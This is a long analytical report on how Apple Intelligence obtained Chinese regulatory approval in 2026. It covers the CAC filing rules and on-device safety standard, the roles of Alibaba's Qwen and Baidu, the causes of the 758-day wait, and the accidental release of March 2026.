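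Lists of blocked terms also go out of date. In July 2026 a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest skyscraper, and mentions of the crash disappeared from popular Chinese social media apps, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026). A writing tool with the previous week's list could still polish a message about the crash. The provider must update its keyword library at least weekly, but a phone only has to receive the changes regularly when it is online. A phone that stays offline for a month can therefore lawfully use a month-old list.

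Providers must also fix the model's security flaws promptly, for example by sending out a patch, and must repeatedly remind people who have gone a long time without a major update. The standard does not require providers to switch off an old model if the owner ignores the reminders. Users must activate the service through an official channel the first time, which gives the provider at least one chance to deliver current settings.

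Misuse is harder to handle because the evidence stays on the phone. TC260-003 required a provider to take action, such as suspending the service, if a user entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day. The current standard lets the provider set these limits but still requires it to announce and apply them. The phone itself has to count the violations. If someone complains about an answer, Apple has to rely on the user to send the text or a log.

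The standard requires the phone to keep safety logs and lets the provider choose whether the phone uploads them when it is online or allows someone to export them locally. Local export matters for Apple, which sells phones partly on privacy, because it appears to let the company comply without receiving a record of what its customers asked. But the record still exists, and the privacy benefit depends on who may export it, how much of the conversation it contains and how long the phone must keep it, none of which the standard specifies.

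### Criticism of political filtering

Human rights groups object that the tests treat political disagreement as a safety problem. HRIC cites a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China has increasingly written political requirements into its technical standards for AI. The standard supports this reading, since it lists subversion and harm to the national image alongside pornography and privacy violations. CSET wrote that the May 2024 draft dealt with some cybersecurity concerns but focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

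HRIC also tried the Chinese model Kimi K3. When asked to evaluate the Chinese leader Xi Jinping or the Party, or to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, it avoided the question and suggested another topic. When asked to evaluate Donald Trump, it gave a direct and detailed answer. HRIC used only a handful of prompts, but other tests produced similar results. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes putting the same questions in simplified Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, using accounts set to New York. All three followed the official line on China's political system and territorial claims, so the filtering also applied to accounts set outside China.

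The wider fear is that people will lose a source of information without noticing. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, a comparative study of Chinese and Western chatbots, warns that AI systems may become extensions of a censorship apparatus. A fluent answer that omits the sensitive part can look complete, whereas other users may spot the gap left by a deleted post.

The government justifies the rules on grounds of security and public order. The stated aims of the Interim Measures are the healthy development of generative AI and the protection of national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. The standard's introduction refers to new cybersecurity risks that urgently need a baseline. Xi has called the risks of AI "unprecedented", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report posted on Slashdot as *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. The report also describes officials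 as wary of regulating so heavily that China falls behind the United States.

Researchers outside China told the newspaper that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, because they show less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Those benefits are a reason to test models before release, but they don't justify the political questions, which a regulator could remove without weakening the protection against self-harm.

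Foreign models also refuse some political requests. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models, including American ones. HRIC reports that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. An iPhone with an American model might therefore also refuse some requests to criticise Beijing. China, however, makes refusal a condition of entering the market, with a pass mark of 95%.

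iPhone owners may notice the filtering most in their private writing. Social media censorship applies to what people publish, but a writing tool handles drafts, diaries and messages to family. The standard's content tests make no exception for private text, so a phone could refuse to proofread a personal letter about June 1989.

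## Which company's models run in the Chinese version

Such a refusal could come from Apple or Alibaba, depending on which feature the user has open. A model that Apple trained for China probably does most of the processing on the phone, Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, handles harder requests if the user agrees to send them, and Baidu supplies image search. Many reports in July 2026 described the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence as "powered by" Qwen, but later evidence points to this narrower role.

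### How Apple chose Alibaba

In 2024 Apple pursued a partnership with Baidu but decided that Baidu did not meet its standards, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly 'Passed Over' DeepSeek as Apple Intelligence Partner* (2025). Apple then assessed models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and passed over DeepSeek. By February 2025 Apple and Alibaba had submitted a first set of jointly developed features to the CAC.

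Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the deal that month at a conference in Dubai. He said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us", as quoted in a later Reuters story, The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Tsai also said Apple would use Alibaba's AI to power its phones in China. Headlines repeated the verb "power", including Preston's *iPhone AI features will be powered by Alibaba in China*.

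Baidu kept a smaller role. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Baidu would handle visual intelligence and search, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. Baidu confirmed in July 2026 that it was working with Apple, but the companies did not say how they would divide the work, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*.

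Test versions of the iPhone software have since made the division clearer. In June 2026 researchers found "Baidu Visual Search" in one of them, and Baidu was the only search partner named in the code, according to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2固件代码曝光，百度视觉搜索组件现身* (2026). In the November test version, visual intelligence has Ask, Translate and Search buttons. Ask uses Qwen, and Search uses Baidu's image search by default, according to DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能*. Baidu therefore fills the role that Google has abroad, and Alibaba handles part of what Bloomberg expected Baidu to handle.

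### What Alibaba said Qwen would do

In July, an Alibaba spokesperson told CNBC that "Qwen will be integrated into Apple Intelligence experiences", as quoted in The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence*. Tolomia paraphrased the statement more strongly, as Qwen powering the service. The Next Web's headline went further and wrongly described Qwen as approved, when the CAC had cleared a service filed by Apple.

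TechNode reported that Alibaba promised text and image understanding and content generation on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, without users having to switch apps. This describes an assistant that users can reach from Apple's software, and does not imply that Qwen also condenses notifications or proofreads emails.

Apple accidentally provided better evidence. *上线仅一天，苹果中国官网下线Apple智能使用阿里千问* (林, 2026) reports that a support page explaining how to use Qwen with Apple Intelligence on a Mac appeared on Apple's Chinese website on 8 August and was gone by the next day. The page described Qwen as an extension for Siri and the writing tools. *苹果中国官网，已删除Apple智能接入阿里千问手册* (王, 2026) reports that Apple then restored the page's earlier version, a guide to using ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence.

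In the Chinese version, Qwen takes ChatGPT's place. MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* (2026) makes the same comparison. Outside China, most of the features work without ChatGPT, so few people would say that ChatGPT powers Apple Intelligence.

Alibaba gave a full description on 31 October, which 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026) reports. Qwen appears in three places:

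- Siri can pass a question to Qwen, along with documents or photos that the user selects.
- The writing tools have a "Qwen Creation" option that produces text and images on a given theme.
- Visual intelligence has an "Ask Qwen" option that identifies what the camera sees.

The user decides whether to turn any of this on. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) lists the same three places.

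Testers found that Siri answers simple questions itself. For shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip, it can hand the user over to Alibaba's Qwen app, which connects to services such as the shopping site Taobao, according to DoNews. Alibaba owns Taobao, so the partnership may bring the company customers as well as prestige.

### The model Apple trained for China

On 14 August Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China. Its three unnamed sources said that Apple had developed the model with Alibaba, which also supported the training. Neither company responded to requests for comment. Reuters called the plan a "dual-track strategy", in which Apple's model would be used alongside Chinese ones, but could not establish how tasks would be divided between them.

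In February 2025, Bloomberg described Apple's own models running on the device, with Alibaba adding a layer that filters their output, according to BGR. The new information was that Apple had trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's help. Reuters presented this as a departure from Apple's reliance on other companies' models, which seems overstated.

Reuters also wrote that Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary AI model in China. Samsung is on the same July list, so the claim holds only if Samsung's service relies on someone else's model. That is plausible, since the Chinese start-up ModelBest is supplying models for Samsung phones.

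"Apple's own model" could mean that Apple trained a model from scratch, further trained one of Alibaba's publicly downloadable Qwen models, or used a large model to write training examples for a small one, a common way of making models that fit on a phone. 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) notes that Reuters did not identify the model's starting point or confirm that it was based on Qwen. If Apple did start from Qwen, "powered by Qwen" would be partly true even of the features that never contact Alibaba.

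爱范儿 guesses at the rest from Apple's newest models for other countries, which Apple trained with Google's help. The smallest has 3 billion parameters. A larger one has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion for any request, which keeps it fast enough for a phone. These figures are a weak guide to the Chinese model, because the first Chinese release leaves out the new Siri and the other features Apple announced in June 2026. The comparison is more useful for guessing how Apple and Alibaba divided the work. For the models used in other countries, Apple chose the design and the training process, while Google contributed technology and computing power. 爱范儿 thinks Alibaba may have played a part similar to Google's by preparing Chinese text, testing the model and tuning it for safety.

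Two other developments encouraged the idea that Qwen itself runs on the iPhone, but they show only that it can run on Apple hardware. Outside developers can adapt downloadable models for Apple's devices without any agreement with Apple, so neither development is much evidence of what Apple chose. In 2025 Alibaba released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips, and BGR took the release as a sign that Apple Intelligence was about to arrive in China. In 2026 a start-up called PrismML compressed a Qwen model from 54 gigabytes to under 4, small enough for an iPhone 15.

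### Three filing numbers

The iPhone's licence records are the best official evidence that the regulator treats Apple's service and Alibaba's models as separate. In October 2026 the MIIT published an updated network access licence for the iPhone Duo that listed three filed AI models. China Daily gave the numbers in *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

| Filing number | Service | Company |
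|---|---|---|
| Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Apple Intelligence | Apple |
| Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 | Tongyi Wanxiang, for images and video | Alibaba |
| ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 | Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Qwen | Alibaba |

Each number begins with the province that received the application. Apple applied in Shanghai, while Alibaba filed Qwen in Zhejiang, its home province, and Wanxiang in Shanghai. The final digits seem to start with a date, which in Apple's case is more than a year before the July notice.

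China Daily described all three models as "newly filed", but Qwen's filing can't be new if its number dates from September 2023, and Alibaba was already on the CAC's first consolidated list. More likely, the ministry had recently added old filing numbers to the phone's record.

Apple has a filing of its own, separate from Alibaba's two, so Apple Intelligence is probably not just Qwen under another name. The separate numbers also suggest that Apple relied on Alibaba's existing filings for requests that go to Qwen. But they don't show how Apple built its model, which could still be a version of Qwen retrained for the phone. Such a version would probably have needed its own number too, just as Nubia filed its "Doubao phone model" separately from ByteDance's Doubao.

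Baidu has no number in the record, although it has generative models. This fits the other evidence that Baidu contributes ordinary image search, which finds existing pictures rather than generating new ones.

### Which model serves which feature

Neither Apple nor Alibaba has published a full list. The following division combines Alibaba's statement, the tests that DoNews relays and the filing numbers.

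| Feature | Likely model or supplier | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, rewriting and summarising text | Apple's model on the phone | Inference |
| Email and notification summaries | Apple's model on the phone | Inference |
| Removing objects from photos, Genmoji | Apple's models on the phone | Inference, weaker for Genmoji |
| Simple questions and commands to Siri | Siri itself | Testers' reports |
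| Harder questions to Siri, questions about documents and photos | Qwen | Alibaba's statement |
| Text from "Qwen Creation" | Qwen | Alibaba's statement |
| Images from "Qwen Creation" | Tongyi Wanxiang | Inference from the filing number |
| Visual intelligence, "Ask" | Qwen | Alibaba's statement and testers' reports |
| Visual intelligence, "Search" | Baidu by default, or an installed app | Testers' reports |

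The inference about Apple's model is based mainly on how the features work abroad and on Apple's filing of an on-device service. The testers also noticed that their iPhone 16 Pro became clearly warm when they used the AI features continuously. On-device computation would heat the phone like that, but unfinished software often does too.

It is less certain whose model runs Genmoji in China because Genmoji generates pictures. Apple uses its own model for this in other countries, but the Wanxiang filing would also give it a Chinese alternative.

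The first Chinese release may lack the middle layer of the foreign design, Apple's own servers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the server-based features would run through Apple's local iCloud partner. But TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reports that by August 2026, text in a test version described requests as staying on the device and not going to Apple. If that is still the design, a task too hard for the phone either goes to Qwen or doesn't get done.

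### Who controls the filter

The Chinese version probably has three layers of content control, and it is not certain that Apple fully controls any of them. Apple trained the on-device model, including any refusals it learned, with Alibaba's support. The phone also has a separate security mechanism. Alibaba applies its own filters to requests sent to Qwen.

The on-device mechanism is the least understood. TechNode described a test version in which the mechanism is required and attributed to a local company. This matches the safety standard, which requires a security module on the device. The phone downloads the mechanism and updates it automatically. The code doesn't name the company. Alibaba is the obvious candidate, since Bloomberg reported in 2025 that it would supply the filtering layer, but no public information rules out Baidu or a specialist firm.

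A company that supplies the weekly keyword revisions could change what text is blocked on millions of iPhones, even if Apple released no new software. Apple might review each update first or simply pass it on. Either way, Apple, as the provider, would answer to the regulator for the result.

One privacy advantage of this arrangement is that, according to the same code, the phone does not send requests to the company that supplies the mechanism. Apple would collect information anonymously and share it in aggregate, though the recipient is not named. The supplier could therefore decide what the phone blocks without learning who tried to write it. These details come from unfinished software, which Apple could still have changed before release.

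### Where requests to Qwen go

Requests to Qwen go from the phone to Alibaba. The phone asks for consent before it sends a question, document or picture. Alibaba says it won't use the requests or replies to train its models. Apple's deleted Mac guide similarly barred Alibaba from using the material to train or improve its models, according to *蘋果助中國Mac用戶連接阿里Qwen AI* (黄, 2026).

The promised ban on training doesn't stop Alibaba from storing requests, and the statement, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, sets no time limit for deletion. The Mac guide required users to sign in to a Qwen account, while the October statement lets them sign in through Apple or with a Qwen account. Signing in makes it easier to connect a request to a person. Outside China, people can use the ChatGPT extension without an account.

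As the provider of Qwen, Alibaba also has its own duties under the Interim Measures. According to the published design, if the phone blocked proofreading of a letter about June 1989, the letter would stay on the phone. Sending the same letter through "Qwen Creation" would pass it to Alibaba, which has a legal duty to respond if it finds a violation.

Under Alibaba's October terms, Qwen is available to anyone who either bought a supported iPhone in China or has both their device location and Apple account set to China. This covers more people than BGR reported in 2025, when it wrote that only devices bought in China would get the local version. An iPhone bought in Paris can therefore qualify if its owner moves to Shanghai and changes the account region. On that wording, a phone bought in Shanghai would also keep Qwen when its owner travels abroad.

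### Objections in Washington

In May 2025, more than a year before the CAC cleared Apple's service, the New York Times reported that the White House and the House of Representatives' select committee on China were scrutinising Apple's partnership with Alibaba. American officials objected because they feared the deal would help Alibaba improve its AI, spread censored Chinese chatbots and expose Apple further to Chinese laws on censorship and data. They had asked Apple what data it would share with Alibaba and what it would promise Chinese regulators.

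Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, worried that Alibaba would collect data to refine its models. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation. The memo made Alibaba a more awkward partner for an American company, though it was not about Apple.

Alibaba's promise not to train on users' requests comes closest to answering Krishnamoorthi. It is a fairly good answer if Alibaba keeps it, though an outsider would find that hard to check. The promise does not address the censorship objection, since content filtering is a condition of offering the service.

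The August 2026 Reuters report makes the fear that Apple is helping Alibaba harder to dismiss. Engineers who help train a model for the iPhone could learn how Apple makes one small and efficient enough to run there, and Alibaba could use that knowledge in its own products. They would learn little about how Apple builds AI from connecting a finished chatbot to Siri. How much they learned depends on what "support" meant. If Alibaba mostly supplied computing power and Chinese text, Apple may have revealed very little.

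## The wait from June 2024 to July 2026

Apple announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, and its Chinese filing is dated 8 July 2026, 758 days later. About a third of that time passed before anyone reported that Apple had applied. The CAC did not respond when the *Financial Times* asked about the delay in 2025, so explanations of the remaining 17 months rely on anonymous sources and the timing of events.

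### From the announcement to the first application

Apple spent part of 2024 pursuing Baidu as its main partner before it settled on Alibaba. Late that year, a senior CAC official said foreign companies without a local partner faced a "difficult and long process", according to Sellers in *Apple partners with Alibaba to developer Apple Intelligence features for iPhone users*. The official said foreign device makers that used already approved models from Chinese companies would find the process "simple and straightforward".

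Running every feature on Alibaba's filed Qwen model would have been easier for Apple, but it apparently chose to use Qwen for harder requests and its own model on the phone. The official's promise of a simple process may therefore never have applied to Apple. The official made these remarks before the tariff dispute of 2025, so they are useful evidence of how the CAC viewed foreign models before trade became an issue.

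On 11 February 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Apple and Alibaba had submitted jointly developed features for approval. Apple hoped to add them to iPhones in a later iOS update. In June, the *Financial Times* wrote that the two companies had submitted several products "this year", as quoted in Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage*. If both outlets' sources were right, the first submission fell between 1 January and 11 February 2025.

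### The application stalls

On 4 June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the applications had stalled at the CAC. Two people familiar with the matter blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. One source said Beijing was taking longer over all deals with an American connection, particularly in sensitive fields such as AI. These deals also needed final clearance from the State Council, China's cabinet, which was involved in the trade talks. The same source said applications could move faster if the State Council agreed. iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025) gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's story.

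The Interim Measures do not mention the State Council's clearance. According to iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China*, this clearance would come after the CAC's approval. If so, Apple had to satisfy a political body after the technical review, with no published criteria or deadline.

Some headlines went further than the *Financial Times*. Christoffel's said China was "forcing" the delays as "trade war leverage", whereas the newspaper's sources cited only the uncertainty between China and the United States. iDrop News pointed out that it was unclear whether Beijing was using the application as a bargaining chip or just scrutinizing American companies more closely. If it was a bargaining chip, approval would require a concession from Washington, whereas extra scrutiny might end once officials had finished checking.

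Either explanation was plausible given the timing. American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% in April, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Launch in China Delayed by U.S.-China Trade Tensions*. The United States exempted some Apple products and later paused the tariffs for 90 days, but the dispute was worsening again by early June.

Apple also had trouble at home. In May, Alibaba's shares slumped after a report that American officials were scrutinising its partnership with Apple (Yang, 2025, *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had raised concerns with both companies, though according to iClarified the bureau could not legally block the deal.

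After June 2025 there was little public news of the application for months. In November a feedback form for Chinese users appeared on Apple's website. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025) described this as a sign of progress. The form suggests that Apple was preparing to collect comments from testers, but it is weak evidence about the regulator, because Apple can post one whenever it likes.

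### The accidental release of 31 March 2026

In the early hours of 31 March 2026, some iPhone owners in mainland China found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" entry in their settings. City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026) reported that it appeared on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models running iOS 26.4. People who switched it on could reportedly use live translation, visual intelligence, photo clean-up, writing tools, AI-generated emoji and Image Playground.

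Users had to download about 9.5 gigabytes of models to activate the features, according to Deep News' *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait*. Apple withdrew the features after roughly an hour. Deep News wrote that people who had already activated them could continue using them, but City News Service reported that those people lost access. Deep News may have been describing only the early hours, before Apple had finished shutting the features off.

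Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, quickly suggested that the release was a mistake. Apple was unlikely to introduce AI in one of its largest markets without an announcement, or in the middle of the night local time. The software also seemed to use Google's reverse image search, which would probably have failed on an ordinary Chinese internet connection because China blocks Google's services.

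Apple confirmed later that day that a software fault was responsible and said it had fixed the problem. Ma reported that, according to Apple, the fault had opened access to models the company normally offers only in other regions. Apple said it had not formally launched the service in mainland China and that a launch would depend on regulatory approval.

Screenshots that circulated online seem to contradict this last point, because they show the assistant answering that it runs on ERNIE, Baidu's family of models. If the screenshots are real, part of a Chinese version may have leaked. But language models' answers about their own identity are unreliable, and a model trained on a lot of Chinese web text may well name a Chinese model. The available features fit Apple's account better. Image Playground was available that night, but Apple has left it out of the first Chinese release. Together with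 the Google search, this suggests that users briefly received the foreign version.

### Apple's legal exposure

On a strict reading, the accident put Apple in breach of the filing rule. The exemption for unreleased AI covers companies that do not offer it to the mainland public, but Apple offered it for about an hour, and the Interim Measures make no exception for mistakes. A regulator could also have asked about the image search, since sending a user's photo to Google's servers abroad may involve exporting personal information.

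The risk from a single hour was small in practice, because the usual first steps under the Interim Measures are a warning or an order to fix the problem, and Apple had already fixed it. The greater danger was to the pending application, since Apple's controls had failed while the regulator was deciding whether to trust them. The application still went through, with a filing date 99 days later.

Apple was also lucky with the timing, since the CAC's campaign against unfiled models began only in April. If the same fault had occurred a few weeks later, officials would have had a prominent example of an unfiled model.

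### Why some reports put the accident in July

Several articles about the July filing dated the accidental release to 15 July, the day of the CAC's notice. Deep News wrote that the beta appeared and disappeared "on the very same day", and Wallstreetcn similarly combined the two events.

The date Deep News gives for the accident is wrong. City News Service published its account on 31 March, and MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) also puts the accident in March. IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval* describes Apple as still waiting for the regulator's approval. Deep News also reports that Apple released the first test version of iOS 26.5 on the day of the accident, but by June Apple was already testing iOS 27.

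The mistake affected how people read the July decision. Both articles listed the reliance on Google's image search among the problems Apple still had to solve after the filing. That observation was more than three months old and probably concerned the foreign version. Researchers had found Baidu's visual search in test software in June, so Apple seems to have made substantial progress in replacing Google before the CAC cleared the service.

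### Counting the days

The table shows how long Apple waited, measured from different starting events to the filing date of 8 July 2026. Measuring to 15 July, when the CAC published the list, adds seven days to each figure.

| Starting point | Date | Days to filing |
|---|---|---|
| Apple announces the features | 10 June 2024 | 758 |
| First report of a submission | 11 February 2025 | 512 |
| *Financial Times* reports the stall | 4 June 2025 | 399 |
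| Date in Apple's filing number | 16 June 2025 | 387 |
| Current safety standard takes effect | 1 November 2025 | 249 |

The first figure is closest to how long customers waited, but it overstates how long the regulator took. Of the 758 days, 246 passed before the first report of a submission.

The best estimate for the whole review is 512 days. This is a minimum if The Information's sources were right, because the companies must have filed before anyone could report it. The *Financial Times* says they filed in 2025, which sets a maximum of 553 days, counted from 1 January. But the filing that succeeded may not have been the one submitted at the start of 2025.

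### What the date in the filing number means

Apple's filing number, which China Daily published in October, ends in 202506160057. The first eight of these digits look like a date, 16 June 2025. It can't be the date of Apple's approval, which came more than a year later, or of its first submission, because the *Financial Times* had reported stalled applications twelve days earlier.

The number for Alibaba's Qwen ends in 20230901, or 1 September 2023, which probably falls near the end of Qwen's review. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) says that Alibaba opened Qwen to the public on 13 September, after the authorities had approved its registration. If the date marked submission, the provincial and national reviews would both have been finished in less than two weeks. Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023) also reported on 1 September that a broker already expected Qwen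 to open.

The CAC published a list of algorithm filings on 1 September 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. Qwen's number might instead take its date from that list, although filing an algorithm is a separate procedure and the two dates might coincide by chance.

Qwen is therefore a poor guide to Apple's number. The format has also changed since 2023. Qwen's number has only the eight digits of the date, while Apple's has four more. Alibaba's image model Tongyi Wanxiang would be a better comparison, since it also went through Shanghai and its number, ending in 202410090024, has the newer format. If Wanxiang passed its filing well after 9 October 2024, the date in the newer format marks an early stage of the process.

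The last four digits offer some support for this. They appear to be a serial number, 0024 for Wanxiang in October 2024 and 0057 for Apple in June 2025. If Shanghai numbers its cases in one continuous series, it added 33 in 250 days, a plausible pace of about one a week. Deep News reported that 171 services had completed the filing in Shanghai by 15 July 2026, so if the number counted completed filings, Apple's would have been close to 171. The series could also restart every January, but 57 would still be a reasonable number for mid-June 2025.

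According to the Guangzhou guide, a company receives its filing number only after passing the national review. The Shanghai office may build that number from the date and serial number it assigned when it opened or accepted the case. If so, the successful application spent 387 days in the official process.

It is unclear what happened to the earlier submission. It might have failed the national review, since the guide requires a service that fails to begin the filing again. Apple might also have replaced it when the design changed. Or the early 2025 papers could have been a preliminary step, since an applicant starts by notifying the provincial office and collecting the official form. None of these explanations is well supported, but all are consistent with an application that had "stalled" in early June and a case number dated twelve days later.

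### How long a filing normally takes

The CAC lists only services that have completed filing, so there is no official average wait, but the early filings allow a rough comparison. Providers could first file under the Interim Measures on 15 August 2023, when the rules took effect. The first models, from eight companies, passed 16 days later, on 31 August, according to Yicai Global.

All 64 services that completed the filing in 2023 did so within 138 days of the measures taking effect. Apple's 387 days is nearly three times as long, and 512 days is almost four times as long.

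The comparison favors the early applicants. The CAC had published its draft rules in April 2023, so officials may have reviewed some models before the formal procedure existed. China's largest AI companies were also an obvious group to approve first. The detailed safety tests came later, in February 2024, and probably slowed reviews. A wait of six months or more in 2025 would therefore not have been very surprising.

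Apple's wait still looks exceptional. In the year to 30 June 2026, another 549 services completed the filing, more than the total before then. Most of the companies behind them presumably applied after Apple, because otherwise hundreds of them would also have waited more than a year.

Alibaba unveiled Qwen on 11 April 2023, the financial journalist 鍾 reported, and opened it to the public 155 days later. By comparison, 246 days passed between Apple's announcement of Apple Intelligence and the first reported submission.

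### Trade tension

The *Financial Times* report is the only direct evidence of why the application stalled, and it links the delay to trade. The timing fits, since the companies submitted their first features shortly before the tariff dispute escalated. The dispute could have affected a technical review through the extra step at the State Council.

However, when the newspaper called the application stalled on 4 June 2025, it had been with the authorities for between 113 and 154 days, about as long as the slowest filings of 2023 could have taken. The length of the wait at that point was therefore not evidence of obstruction, and the claim depends on what the two sources knew. Their account also covers only the first few months. Apple waited another 399 days after the report, and the conditions of June 2025 may not have lasted that long.

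Samsung's inclusion also weakens this explanation. The company is South Korean and was not a party to the dispute between Washington and Beijing, but its service appeared on the same list as Apple's, as did those of five Chinese makers. If trade had been the main obstacle, China would more likely have approved Apple's service later than its rivals'.

The shared date does not rule out trade as a reason for the delay, though. Chinese makers were already selling phones with AI features, so they lost little while the CAC cleared no on-device services. If the government wanted to hold Apple back, it could have done so by leaving the whole category closed, without singling out an American company.

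### Caution about a foreign provider

The CAC official's remarks in late 2024 are the best evidence that being foreign mattered, and the record of foreign filings is consistent with that. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant became the first large model from a foreign company to pass in Beijing, and one of the first in the country. By then the filing rule had been in force for more than two years, and 163 generative AI models in Beijing had passed.

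The number of foreign filings may be small partly because many foreign AI companies do not offer their services in mainland China and so are unlikely to have applied. The figures cover only completed filings, so they do not show how many foreign applicants failed or gave up.

Mercedes passed about eight months before Apple, which shows that the CAC was willing to clear a foreign company and an assistant built into a product. Mercedes used Skylark, a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. This is close to the "simple and straightforward" route the official had described. Samsung, with ModelBest as a supplier, may have taken a similar route.

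Apple stands out because it trained its own model for China. The regulator may have worried more about who had shaped the model on a phone than about who sold the phone. The CAC had already examined Qwen and Skylark, so an official reviewing a derivative of either could build on that work. More of the review of Apple's model would have had to start from scratch, even though Alibaba had helped with the training. This explanation is weaker if Apple started from Qwen, as it may have done.

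### No established practice for phones

Throughout the wait, nobody had yet completed a filing in Apple's category. Apple's case number dates from June 2025, more than four months before the safety standard's section on devices took effect. A provincial office that received Apple's application before then would have had to improvise the tests or wait.

The CAC probably settled how to examine on-device models and then cleared the first group together. This explains the shared announcement better than the other theories do, because seven companies from three countries, some using their own models and some using a supplier's, are unlikely to have finished unrelated reviews in time for one notice. The law firm Merits & Tree treated the notice as a milestone in on-device AI's move from demonstrations to practical use.

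The lack of a procedure did not stop Huawei and Xiaomi from offering AI features on their phones, possibly because some Chinese phone makers already had general filings and Apple did not. Xiaomi's XiaoAi assistant, for example, passed the filing process in January 2024, according to TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator*.

The CAC could have given Apple a general filing of the same sort. The Interim Measures don't require a separate category for phones, so the regulator chose to create one and chose how long to take. Even after the standard took effect, 249 days passed before Apple's filing date. The missing procedure probably explains why Apple's application moved slowly in 2025, but it doesn't fully explain why the CAC took until July 2026.

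The dates in the other companies' filing numbers would be a good test of whether the delay was specific to Apple. If their cases also date from mid-2025, a cause common to all phone makers becomes much more likely. If they date from the spring of 2026, Apple waited far longer than its rivals for the same decision, and the reason probably had to do with Apple.

### Apple's own engineering

Apple was probably responsible for much of the wait before February 2025. It had to find a partner, agree on how to divide the work and adapt the features before it could submit anything for approval.

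After that, engineering is a less convincing explanation for the wait. Apple Intelligence has supported Chinese since iOS 18.4, according to BGR, so language was not an obstacle for long. The Guangzhou guide requires applicants to supply test accounts with and without the extra content filters. If Shanghai follows the same procedure, Apple must have had a working version when it applied. The accidental release also showed that iPhones in China could run the features.

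Apple's features could have worked and still failed the safety tests. A provincial office can send an application back until the company corrects the model, and from November 2025 Apple had to meet a revised standard. There would have been no public evidence of improvements in how the model answered political questions, and each round of corrections would have looked to outsiders like regulatory delay, even if officials were waiting for Apple.

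Apple also did not have everything ready when China approved the filing in July 2026, since the first public release came only in December. Part of that gap came from the separate licences for phones, so it is only modest evidence that the engineering was unfinished. It does suggest that approval in the summer of 2025 would not have put the features on Chinese iPhones immediately.

The lack of a procedure for phones was probably the main cause of the wait after June 2025, because only this explains both when the first clearances came and why such varied companies received them. Trade tension may have made officials slower to create the procedure, or less willing to make an exception for Apple in the meantime. The CAC official's warning suggests that a foreign company with its own model was unlikely to get one even without that tension.

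## The notice of 15 July 2026

The notice that ended Apple's wait consists of a title, one sentence and a table. The CAC published it on the afternoon of 15 July through its account on the messaging app WeChat, and the state news agency reposted it at 16:11 as *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (新华网, 2026). The notice is also on the CAC's website, and Merits & Tree's July monthly gives the address.

### The sentence and its legal basis

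The CAC cited only the Interim Measures as its legal basis. It wrote that the cyberspace authorities and "relevant departments" had been handling filings under the measures and were now publishing seven new ones. It cited no particular article and did not mention the safety standard or the labelling rules. The notice is good evidence that Apple completed the filing, but it contains no test results for Apple's model.

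The CAC didn't name the "relevant departments" either. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing sources, that Apple's application also needed clearance from the State Council. The phrase "relevant departments" doesn't show whether Apple got that clearance, because it could just as well mean the ministries that helped issue the Interim Measures.

Apple Intelligence is the only service named in the sentence, and the other six appear only in the table. This suggests that the regulator was not trying to play down its approval of an American company.

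### Apple's entry

| Item | Apple's entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Apple智能 (Apple Intelligence) |
| Filing entity | Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) |
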